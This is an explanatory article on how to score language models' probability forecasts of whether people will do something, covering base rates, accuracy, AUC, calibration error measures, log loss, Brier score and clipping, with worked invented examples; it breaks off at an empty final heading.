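# Scoring a language model's probability forecasts of yes/no human behaviour

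## What it means to forecast whether a person will do something

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. People now describe someone to such a program and ask whether that person will buy a product, vote, move house or have a child, and they often read the answer as a probability. They can test that reading by waiting to see whether the person does it.

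A forecaster takes a description of a person and a situation and gives a probability, between 0 and 1, that the person will do a particular thing. Someone later records the *binary outcome*, which is 1 if the person did it and 0 if not. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) write the problem as a pair (X, Y), where X is the description and Y the outcome. They treat a language model with a fixed question template as one *prediction rule* among many. A regression and a relative's guess are also prediction rules, and the same scores apply to all of them.

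A forecast of Y can be scored only if Y has a definition and a deadline. No answer to "Will she have a child?" can be marked wrong until someone adds a date, so a Dutch data challenge on births fixed the years that counted. The wait between forecast and outcome can be short or last years. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) has a short wait. Its model forecasts whether a user of the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu will like or dislike another reader's comment, based on 3 to 72 of that user's earlier reactions. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and Yeoh, 2026) looks much further ahead, training a 24-billion-parameter model to forecast how lives turn out from records of life events in panel studies, which return to the same people over many years.

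The probability can come from three places. A *token probability* is the probability the model assigns to an answer such as Yes as the next token (a word or piece of a word). A *stated probability* is a number the model writes in its answer, such as 0.3 or 30%. A *sampled frequency* is the share of yes answers when someone asks the model the same question many times.

### Why the right answer is often not near 0 or 1

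One of Gao and colleagues' prompts describes a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child, 14 years of education and a job in architecture or engineering. Some men who fit this description own their homes and others rent. A forecaster who has only the description can't tell which is which, so it must give them all the same probability of owning. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, call such people "observationally identical". They point out that forecasting for one of them amounts to estimating an average for the whole group. For a yes/no outcome, that average is the share of the group for whom the answer is yes.

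The algebra is short. Suppose a share p of the people with some description act, and the forecaster gives q. The expected squared gap between forecast and outcome is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p, so the best forecast is the frequency. The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the forecast. At p = 0.3 it is 0.21, and it reaches zero only if everyone with that description does the same thing. So a forecaster who gives 0.3 and then sees the person act hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and it takes many cases to judge the forecast. Schwager and colleagues similarly treat each click as one draw from the choices the user could plausibly have made.

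The correct forecast depends on what the prompt says about the person. Suppose 60% of people in a woman's age group vote, but 90% of those who voted in the last four elections do. If she voted in all four, 0.6 is the correct forecast given only her age, and 0.9 is correct given her age and voting record. The forecast also depends on the population, because people who fit the same description can vote at different rates in different countries or years. For this reason, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), which tests models on US census records, names the population at the start of each prompt.

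*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on real people. In the 2026 version of the study, one model (Claude Opus 5.5) predicted the survey answers of 1,052 US adults. It matched 60.4% of the answers when given only demographics, and 72.8% when given a two-hour interview and the person's other survey answers. For 200 of these people the researchers also asked the model for probabilities. These agreed closely with the observed frequencies under both descriptions, but the probabilities based on demographics alone distinguished less between one case and another. On a measure where giving everyone the sample's overall distribution of answers scores about 0.057, the demographic prompt reached 0.062 and the richer one 0.102.

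Statisticians call uncertainty in a forecast *epistemic* if more information would remove it, and *aleatoric* if it would remain even if the forecaster knew everything relevant. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart.

Lundberg and colleagues investigated why such predictions fail, using a US study that had followed children from birth. Hundreds of researchers had already tried to predict these children's school grades at 15 from 12,942 survey variables collected up to age 9. The best model scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. (Grades aren't a yes/no outcome, but the same reasoning applies.) Interviewers then asked 40 of the families what had happened. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, but he reported 1.75. During the term being measured, he had attended his online school from the basement,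 where he often played video games, and a survey at age 9 could not have recorded that. In other cases, the missing information already existed at age 9, such as one girl's social network, and researchers could have asked about it in a survey.

Lundberg and colleagues classify both kinds of case as "irreducible error" because neither can be predicted from the survey alone. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to the term, arguing that error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information and that nobody can know when no reducible error remains. Predictability also depends on the question. Someone's vote is easier to forecast for the next election than for three elections on, and asking whether someone will have a child leaves a different amount to chance than asking when.

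Lundberg and colleagues' usage is the practical one for scoring a model, because a model can only work from the description it is given. Yan and Rahal's warning applies to what people conclude from a poor score. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports low predictability across hundreds of life outcomes, and little gain from machine learning over a simple procedure. This result is limited to one dataset and the methods tried on it, and does not show how predictable the same lives would be from other data.

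One way to estimate the remaining chance is to ask people the same question twice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a survey that repeated some questions after about four weeks. It split the variance in people's departures from the average answer into a stable part (61.2%) and noise (38.8%). No forecaster could have predicted the noise if it is unrelated to the predictions. Park and colleagues' participants repeated their answers after two weeks 79.5% of the time, and 88.4% of the time on yes/no questions. These figures are for survey answers. For most behaviour, the size of the remaining chance is a guess, because nobody can rerun, for example, the year in which somebody did or didn't move house.

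### One person, a group's share, or a part to play

A forecast can be about one person or a group. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompts that ask how a type of person would respond from "digital twins", which use one individual's records to predict how that person would respond. A prompt can also ask what percentage of a group will act.

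Chance matters much less when forecasting the percentage of people who will act than when forecasting what one person will do. Among 10,000 people who each have a 0.3 probability of acting and don't influence one another, the share who act will almost always be within a point or two of 30%, though each person's action is as uncertain as before. The error in a forecast of the percentage is therefore mostly the model's own, and it can be large. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this error with that of polling real people. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. On 250 poll questions from after the models' training, sixteen models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a random sample of 49 typically misses by about 7 percentage points.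 Estimating the percentage from sixteen simulated individuals was not consistently more accurate than asking the model for it directly.

An accurate forecast of the share of a group that will do something is no evidence of accurate forecasts for individuals. Ahn and colleagues argue that if a set of predictions is shuffled at random among the people, the group's predicted distribution stays the same, but the predictions no longer match the people they were made for. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on four tasks and found cases where accuracy on individuals rose while the fit to the group got worse.

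Many studies have the model play the person instead of asking it for a forecast. Gao and colleagues give the model the Tennessee man's life as its own "persona" and ask, "do you own a house or apartment or do you rent?" The model answers with a digit, which they score as a prediction. The digit can serve as one, but a single answer leaves out the probability.

Suppose 30% of people who fit some description move house within a year. A model that simulates each of them and always answers no is right 70% of the time, but its simulated group contains no movers. A model that answers yes at random 30% of the time gets the group rate right, but its answers match the individuals only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If the model can only answer yes or no, it has to give up some accuracy on individuals to match the group. If it can give probabilities, it can forecast 0.3 for each person, which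 matches the group rate without guessing who will move.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports something like the first pattern. Of 340 Americans, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. Three models, each reduced to its most common answer over ten runs, predicted that response for 0%, 1% and 5% of the same people. A conventional regression that gave one answer per person also produced a narrower spread than the people did, so some narrowing comes from giving a single answer, but one of the models narrowed the spread far more. Repeating the question may not restore the spread. When Park and colleagues ran their interview-based simulations twice, the two runs agreed on 96% of answers, while the people themselves repeated 80% of theirs.

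### From a probability to a yes or a no

In an invented population of 1,000 people, 150 do the behaviour being forecast. The *base rate*, also called prevalence, is the share of the tested population who did the behaviour, here 15%. Three forecasters give their probabilities in advance.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Number of people | How many of them act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 1,000 | 150 |
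| B | 0.99 | 150 | 90 |
| B | 0.01 | 850 | 60 |
| C | 0.60 | 150 | 90 |
| C | 0.0706 | 850 | 60 |

C sorts people exactly as B does, into the same 150 and the same 850, and attaches different numbers.

To count right and wrong answers, we turn each probability above a chosen *threshold* into a yes and the rest into a no. The usual threshold is 0.5, which produces the fewest mistakes when the probabilities are correct. The *confusion matrix* then sorts people into four cells: true positives (forecast yes, and the person acts), false positives (forecast yes, but the person doesn't act), false negatives (forecast no, but the person acts) and true negatives (forecast no, and the person doesn't act). *Accuracy* is the share of people who are true positives or true negatives.

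| Forecaster | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 150 | 850 | 85% |
| B | 90 | 60 | 60 | 790 | 88% |
| C | 90 | 60 | 60 | 790 | 88% |

A is 85% accurate even though it gives everyone the same forecast, because most people don't act. B and C are only three points more accurate, although they identify a group whose members act at four times the base rate. B and C have the same accuracy because 0.99 and 0.60 are both above the threshold, 0.01 and 0.0706 are both below it, and accuracy doesn't depend on how far a forecast is from the threshold. That distance does matter to anyone who uses the probabilities. A shop that took B's 0.99 at face value would expect nearly all of the 150 people in the group to buy, but only 90 would.

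*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank people who act above people who don't, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who acts has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and giving everyone the same score gives 0.5.

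Accuracy and AUC can rank forecasters differently, and in Schwager and colleagues' study of likes they gave opposite rankings. The researchers compared two sizes of a language model, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, with a rule that forecasts each user's next reaction from that user's past share of likes. The rule had the highest accuracy (59.0%), followed by the larger model (53.6%) and the smaller (49.1%). The order was reversed for AUC: 0.613 for the smaller model, 0.587 for the larger and 0.549 for the rule. The smaller model ranked comments best, yet its accuracy was below the 50% expected from a coin flip, so 0.5 was a poor threshold for its scores. In this dataset 61% of reactions were likes, so answering "like" every time would have been more accurate than all three.

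B and C have the same AUC, however, because they rank the 1,000 people in the same order. Only a score that uses the probabilities themselves can distinguish them.

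## Calibration and how to measure it

Forecasts are *calibrated* if, among all the people who receive the same forecast, the share who act equals that forecast. If r is the forecast and Y the outcome, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | forecast = r) = r

for every value r that the forecaster uses. Of the people given 0.2, one in five should act. Of the people given 0.7, seven in ten should.

In the invented population of 1,000, forecaster C meets this condition because 90 of the 150 people given 0.60 act, as do 60 of the 850 given 0.0706. Forecaster B doesn't, because only 60% of the people given 0.99 act. Forecaster A gives everyone 0.15, and 150 of the 1,000 act, so A is perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts don't distinguish between people. Cruz and colleagues point out that a constant forecast equal to the base rate is calibrated by definition. Good calibration alone is therefore no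 evidence that a model can distinguish people who are more likely to act from those who are less likely to.

The probability in the definition is a frequency in a particular population. If A makes the same forecasts in a town where 30% of people act, every forecast is 0.15 too low. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a medical case in which this mattered. Researchers tested two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients about equally well (AUC 0.771 and 0.776), but the second overestimated their risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206.

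Calibration also depends on what the forecaster knows, though less obviously. The definition groups people only by the forecast they got, so two forecasters with different information can both be calibrated. In the earlier voting example, suppose half of the age group are regular voters, 90% of whom will vote, and 30% of the other half will vote. Giving everyone 0.6 is calibrated, and so is giving the regular voters 0.9 and the rest 0.3, but the second set of forecasts is far more useful.

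### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

A, B and C use one or two values each, but a language model may give 300 different forecasts for 400 people. If only one person got 0.37, the share of people with that forecast who acted is either 0 or 1. Analysts therefore usually group similar forecasts into *bins*, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and compute the average forecast and the share of people who acted in each bin. A *reliability diagram*, or calibration plot, shows each bin as a point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share who acted on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. A point below the diagonal means that the forecasts in that bin were too high.

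The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of people in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share who acted in bin b − average forecast in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of people in bin b and n is the total.

| Forecaster | Bin | People | Average forecast | Share who acted | Gap | Gap × share of people |
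|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1–0.2 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0–0.1 | 850 | 0.01 | 0.0706 | 0.0606 | 0.0515 |
| B | 0.9–1 | 150 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.0585 |
| C | 0–0.1 | 850 | 0.0706 | 0.0706 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.6–0.7 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

A and C have an ECE of 0. B's ECE is 0.0515 + 0.0585 = 0.110, so its forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. The small gap among the 850 adds almost as much to this total as the large gap among the 150.

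The diagram shows that B is too high for one group and too low for the other. The 0.110 doesn't show this, because the formula takes the absolute value of each error. For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends the diagram, with confidence intervals, as the main tool for assessing calibration.

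### Three weaknesses of ECE

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all of B's forecasts go into a single bin, the average forecast is 0.157, the share who acted is 0.15, and the ECE falls from 0.110 to 0.007. B's forecasts are no better than before, but those that are too high now cancel those that are too low within the bin. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) lists this cancellation among the known problems of ECE with a fixed set of bins.

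Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but make a second problem worse. In a small sample, the share of people who act differs from the true probability by chance, and because ECE counts every difference as positive, these differences don't cancel. Suppose C makes forecasts for only 100 people, 15 at 0.60 and 85 at 0.0706, and these are the true probabilities. The expected gap in a bin of n_b people with true probability r is roughly 0.8 × √(r(1 − r)/n_b), or about 0.10 for the 15 people and 0.02 for the 85. C's ECE will average about 0.03, although its true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 people it would average about 0.01.

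Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating forecasters whose true error they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated forecasters, for whom any deviation counts as error. In a test with a 5% false alarm rate, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. The simulated forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts near 0 have less noise, so the figures for a rare behaviour would differ, but a study of a few hundred people is still too small to show good calibration.

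To find out how much of an ECE could be due to chance, a tester can assume the forecasts are correct, simulate each person's outcome using the forecast probability, compute the ECE, and repeat this thousands of times. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, did this for a model that classifies the results of medical trials. On 1,218 cases, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above 0.0184 one time in twenty. The model's actual ECE was 0.0168, which is within the range expected from chance.

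The third weakness appears when few people act, because nearly all sensible forecasts are low. Suppose 2% of people move house in a given quarter. A forecaster gives 0.01 to 500 people and 0.03 to another 500, but 3% of the first group move and 1% of the second. The forecaster has ranked the groups in the wrong order, and each forecast is off by 0.02, which is as large as the base rate. All 1,000 forecasts fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1, where the average forecast and the share who moved are both 0.02, so the ECE is 0.

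The upper bins are nearly empty. If three people got forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8, the observed share in that bin can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so its point on the diagram is mostly noise. The bin also adds almost nothing to the ECE, because its weight is only 3/1,000. But these may be the people a user of the forecasts cares about.

Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 people who had the event and 200 who didn't for a precise calibration curve. Meeting that minimum takes about 1,330 people at a base rate of 15% and 10,000 at 2%.

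### Alternatives to fixed bins

The simplest change is to use *equal-count bins*. The analyst sorts people by forecast and cuts the list into groups of equal size, so bins are narrow where forecasts are dense, and none is nearly empty. In the house-moving example, two equal-count bins separate the 0.01s from the 0.03s, and the ECE rises from 0 to its correct value of 0.02. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-count bins consistently less biased than equal-width ones. Errors can still cancel within a bin, though. Two equal-count bins for B group 350 of the people given 0.01 with the 150 given 0.99, and the ECE is about 0.068 instead of 0.110. With ten bins it is 0.104.

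The best number of bins depends on the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bin and the number of bins that minimizes them. In Plaud and colleagues' version of this result, the best number grows with the cube root of the sample size, so it doubles when the sample has eight times as many people.

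**Slope and intercept.** A logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts needs no bins. Write logit(r) for ln(r/(1 − r)), the logarithm of the odds, and fit

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β × logit(r).

Calibrated forecasts give α = 0 and β = 1. A slope β below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme (too near 0 and 1), and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. B has only two groups, so its slope can be calculated by hand. The forecasts have logits of 4.60 and −4.60, and the observed frequencies have logits of 0.41 and −2.58, so the slope is (0.41 + 2.58)/9.19 = 0.32. B's log-odds are therefore about three times as spread out as they should be. C has a slope of 1. The slope for A can't be estimated because all its forecasts have the same value.

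The intercept can be fitted in two ways, which give different values. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* fits α and β together, so B's intercept is −1.09. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) fix β at 1 and fit only α, so that α measures only whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. B's intercept is then −0.88, where a negative value means too high. Although this is a large shift in log-odds, B's forecasts add up to 157 expected actors against 150 real ones, because such a shift changes probabilities near 0 and 1 very little. The ratio of observed to expected actors (150/157 = 0.96) is easier to read, as Van Calster and colleagues note.

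Slope and intercept need less data than a full curve, and Van Calster and colleagues (2019) consider it defensible to report only these two in a small dataset. However, they describe only a straight line, so forecasts that are too high in the middle of the range and too low on either side can still have a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0.

**Cumulative differences.** Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, propose a measure with no bins and nothing to tune. Sort the people from lowest forecast to highest, putting ties in random order, and keep a running total of outcome minus forecast:

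C_k = (1/n) × Σ (Y_j − r_j), summed over the first k people.

If the forecasts are calibrated, C_k fluctuates around zero. It climbs where forecasts are too low and falls where they are too high. The measure is the highest value of C_k minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. For B, C_k climbs over the first 850 people to (60 − 8.5)/1,000 = 0.0515, then falls over the last 150 by (148.5 − 90)/1,000 = 0.0585, ending at −0.007. The range is about 0.0585. It is smaller than the ECE because it measures only the worst single stretch of forecasts, while the ECE adds up the errors from all of them.

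In a large sample of calibrated forecasts, chance alone produces a range that averages about 1.6 × √(Σ r_j(1 − r_j))/n. For B that average is 0.005, and the observed range is nearly twelve times as large.

**Held-out estimation.** Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the same quantity as ECE but avoid its upward bias. They split the data into five parts and use four of them to fit a function g that maps each forecast to an estimated frequency. For people in the fifth part, g serves only to decide whether a forecast looks too low or too high. The estimate is the average of

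sign(g(r) − r) × (Y − r),

with each part taking its turn as the fifth. For B, g(0.99) is below 0.99 and g(0.01) is above 0.01, so the two groups contribute 0.39 and 0.0606 as before and the total is again 0.110. For C, g differs from r only through noise. Outcomes in the fifth part had no influence on that noise, so positive and negative terms cancel on average and the expected estimate is zero. A wrong sign can only pull the estimate down, which makes it a lower bound on the true error in expectation.

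Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on the predictions of 176 real classifiers. They redrew the outcomes from known probabilities so that the true error was known. Most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while the held-out versions did so in 13% to 34%. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was more accurate than its reputation suggests, and statistically tied with the default held-out method. For most studies of human behaviour, equal-count bins, a plot and a simulated chance level are probably enough. The held-out method is worth using when forecasts are already close to calibrated, because the bias of ECE is then largest relative to the error it measures.

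### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an act

Much of the literature on language models uses "calibration" in a different sense. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses it for the match between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. This suits exam questions, where it doesn't matter whether the right answer was A or B. In forecasts of whether a person will act, the two outcomes aren't interchangeable.

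*Folding* a forecast r turns it into a chosen answer and a confidence. The answer is yes if r is above 0.5 and no otherwise, and the confidence is the larger of r and 1 − r. Forecasts of 0.10 and 0.90 then fall in the same bin, because 0.10 becomes "no, with confidence 0.90" and 0.90 becomes "yes, with confidence 0.90".

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people will buy a product, and a forecaster gives these numbers:

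| Forecast | People | How many buy | Confidence in the likelier answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 900 | 50 | 0.90 | 850 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 50 | 0.90 | 50 |

The confidence is 0.90 for everyone, and 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so the ECE computed on confidence is exactly 0. Computed on the probability of buying, the ECE is 0.08, because only half of the people given 0.90 buy, and only 5.6% of those given 0.10 do. A shop that added up the forecasts would order stock for 180 buyers and get 100. The ECE on confidence doesn't show these errors because it pools the yes and no answers, and the many noes, which are right 94.4% of the time, offset the few yeses, which are right half the time.

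With bins symmetric around 0.5, folding cannot raise the ECE, because it combines the errors from the two ends of the scale before taking the absolute value, so they may cancel. They don't cancel for B, which is overconfident at both ends, so its folded ECE is still 0.99 − 0.88 = 0.11.

The word "overconfident" has the same ambiguity. A forecast of 0.05 for people who act 15% of the time is too low, but it is called overconfident because the forecaster is too sure they won't act. A forecast of 0.15 for people who act 5% of the time is too high, but it is called underconfident. Cruz and colleagues report both an ECE for the probability of the event and a "confidence bias" for the likelier answer. Readers of other papers should check which kind of measure they use.

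Developers of current models seldom publish even their calibration on exam questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. All of them give results on dozens of tests, but none gives calibration. OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 did include it, but later releases dropped the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. Calibration on exam questions would in any case be of limited help to someone forecasting house moves, because it applies to a different population and a different kind of outcome. Anyone who wants to use a model's probabilities of behaviour has to test them on people like those the forecasts are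 for.

### Calibration within subgroups

Forecasts can be calibrated for a population as a whole and wrong for every group within it. Suppose the 150 people to whom C gives 0.60 are 75 renters and 75 homeowners, and that 60 of the renters act but only 30 of the homeowners. In total, 90 of the 150 people act, which matches the forecast. But the forecast is 0.20 too low for renters and 0.20 too high for homeowners.

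The stricter condition is P(Y = 1 | forecast = r, group = g) = r for every group g considered. Computer scientists call forecasts that satisfy it for many groups *multicalibrated*. Cruz and colleagues checked the condition by race when models forecast whether Americans earned more than $50,000. In the two worst cases, Black respondents got scores 0.17 and 0.13 lower on average than Asian respondents with the same true probability. Most of the models they tested had smaller gaps.

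With enough subgroups, some will look badly calibrated by chance, especially small ones. To account for this, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, divide each group's cumulative range D by σ = √(Σ r_j(1 − r_j))/n, the noise expected in a group of n people. Their overall score is the largest of these ratios, rescaled so that the value for the whole population is its ordinary D. For the 75 renters, D is at least 0.20 and σ is 0.057, so the ratio is at least 3.5, whereas calibrated forecasts would average about 1.6. If there were only 15 renters and 12 of them acted, the gap would still be 0.20, but dividing it by σ would give 1.6, which is no reason to suspect the forecasts.

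The strictest version of this condition requires the forecast for every possible description of a person to equal the frequency of the behaviour among the people who fit that description. Van Calster and colleagues call this *strong calibration* and consider it unachievable in practice. A gives everyone the same number, so it fails this test wherever people with different descriptions act at different rates. Its ECE is still 0, but log loss and the Brier score penalize it for not distinguishing between these people.

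## Log-likelihood and what it rewards

The *likelihood* of a set of outcomes is the probability a forecaster gave to exactly what happened. If someone gives three people probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first one acts, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 (treating the three as independent). For 1,000 people this product is far too small to read, so analysts add up logarithms instead. If r_i is the forecast for person i and Y_i the outcome, the *log-likelihood* is

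LL = Σ [Y_i ln r_i + (1 − Y_i) ln(1 − r_i)].

For each person, only the term for what that person did counts; the other is zero. *Log loss* is −LL/n, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what each person did. Lower log loss is better. With natural logarithms, it is measured in *nats*.

A forecaster who gives everyone 0.5 has a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693, whatever people do. In the invented population of 1,000, the log loss is 0.423 for A, 0.561 for B and 0.318 for C. Raising e to the power of minus the log loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each forecaster assigned to the actual outcomes: 0.66 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.73 for C.

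So B does worse than A, even though A uses only the base rate. About 98% of B's loss comes from the 120 people whose actual behaviour it gave a probability of 0.01. Each adds 4.61 to the total, compared with 0.01 for each of the other 880.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that a person will act with probability p, but reports q. The expected log loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

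and its derivative is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p and nowhere else. Reporting q instead of p costs, on average,

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call d the *relative entropy*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the Brier score, the earlier algebra for squared error gives the same result with a different penalty, (q − p)². A score is *strictly proper* if only the honest report optimizes its expected value.

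Some natural-looking scores fail this test, including the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which falls as q falls whenever p is below 0.5. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.15 therefore does best by reporting 0. In the population of 1,000, A's average absolute error is 0.255, while a forecaster who gave everyone 0 would have an average error of 0.15.

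Accuracy has a milder flaw, which is that it doesn't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, for which Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both forecasts count as a yes, so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better).

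Log-likelihood is a proper score, which means that no other set of numbers can beat the true probabilities on average. A tester who picks the model with the best log-likelihood therefore isn't systematically picking one that exaggerates.

### Why the two scores disagree about B

The Brier scores are 0.128 for A, 0.118 for B and 0.092 for C. Both scores put C first, but the Brier score prefers B to A and log loss prefers A to B. The costs per person show where they part:

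| Forecaster and case | People | Log loss for each | Squared error for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gave 0.15, person doesn't act | 850 | 0.163 | 0.0225 |
| A gave 0.15, person acts | 150 | 1.897 | 0.7225 |
| B gave 0.99 to what happened | 880 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| B gave 0.01 to what happened | 120 | 4.605 | 0.9801 |

B has fewer bad misses than A (120 against 150), and its other forecasts add almost no penalty. Under squared error, the penalty for one of B's misses is only 1.36 times the penalty for one of A's, so B scores better overall. Under log loss the ratio is 2.43, and B scores worse.

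Both scores can also be split into parts. Group people by the forecast they got, and write r for the forecast in a group, o for the share of the group who acted, and π for the base rate. Then, averaging over people,

log loss = (log loss of the base rate) + average of d(o, r) − average of d(o, π),

and the Brier score has the same form with squared differences in place of d. The second term is the calibration part. It is the price of reporting r when o was the right number. The third is the discrimination part, the credit for sorting people into groups whose rates differ from the base rate. (This is discrimination in the same sense as before, though the AUC measures it on another scale.)

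| Score | Forecaster | Base-rate score | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | A | 0.423 | 0 | 0 | 0.423 |
| Log loss | B | 0.423 | 0.244 | 0.105 | 0.561 |
| Log loss | C | 0.423 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.318 |
| Brier | A | 0.1275 | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| Brier | B | 0.1275 | 0.0259 | 0.0357 | 0.1177 |
| Brier | C | 0.1275 | 0 | 0.0357 | 0.0918 |

Any mismatch in the last digit is due to rounding. B and C get the same credit because they sort people identically. B's credit is larger than its penalty under the Brier score, but under log loss its penalty is more than twice its credit.

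Yang and colleagues trace the split of the Brier score to a 1973 paper by Murphy. They describe its calibration part as the ECE, but that part squares the gaps between forecast and observed frequencies, while ECE takes their absolute values. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, has a good example of forecasts that do worse on calibration but better on the other part. Language models forecast 1,367 events traded on the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport, all settled before October 11, 2025. The market's prices had an ECE of 0.069, worse than any of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, but a Brier score of 0.187, better than four of the five.

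If nearly every person has a different forecast, the discrimination credit looks perfect, so analysts have to bin the forecasts or fit a smooth curve before computing it. Binning causes the same problems as it does for ECE.

### Zeros, ones and clipping

Bob's forecast of 1 has an expected Brier score of 0.40 but an infinite expected log loss. There is a 0.4 chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case he gave the actual outcome a probability of 0, and −ln 0 is infinite. One such case makes the average log loss infinite, however many people the average covers. This is a realistic concern for language models, which can easily write "0%" or "100%".

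The usual remedy is *clipping*: the analyst replaces 0 and 1 by values such as 0.01 and 0.99 before scoring. Suppose B had rounded its forecasts to 0 and 1. Its scores then depend on the clip:

| Values replacing 0 and 1 | B's log loss | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 0.1200 |
| 0.001 and 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.1198 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.1177 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.1105 |

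A's forecasts are all 0.15, so none of these clips changes them, and A's log loss stays at 0.423. A beats B with a clip of 0.01 but loses with a clip of 0.05. The order changes at about 0.04, and neither the data nor the theory determines which side of 0.04 is right. A clip of 10⁻¹⁵ gives B a log loss of 4.14, even though it barely changes the forecasts. Under the Brier score, B is ahead of A at every clip in the table.

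Clipping can also worsen a good forecaster's score when the behaviour is rare. If 0.2% of people act, a forecaster who gives everyone a probability of 0.002 has a log loss of 0.0144. A floor of 0.01 raises each forecast to 0.01 and the loss to 0.0192, an increase of a third. A study that reports log loss for stated probabilities should therefore give the clip value, the number of forecasts it changed, and whether another reasonable value would change the ranking.

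### The case for each score

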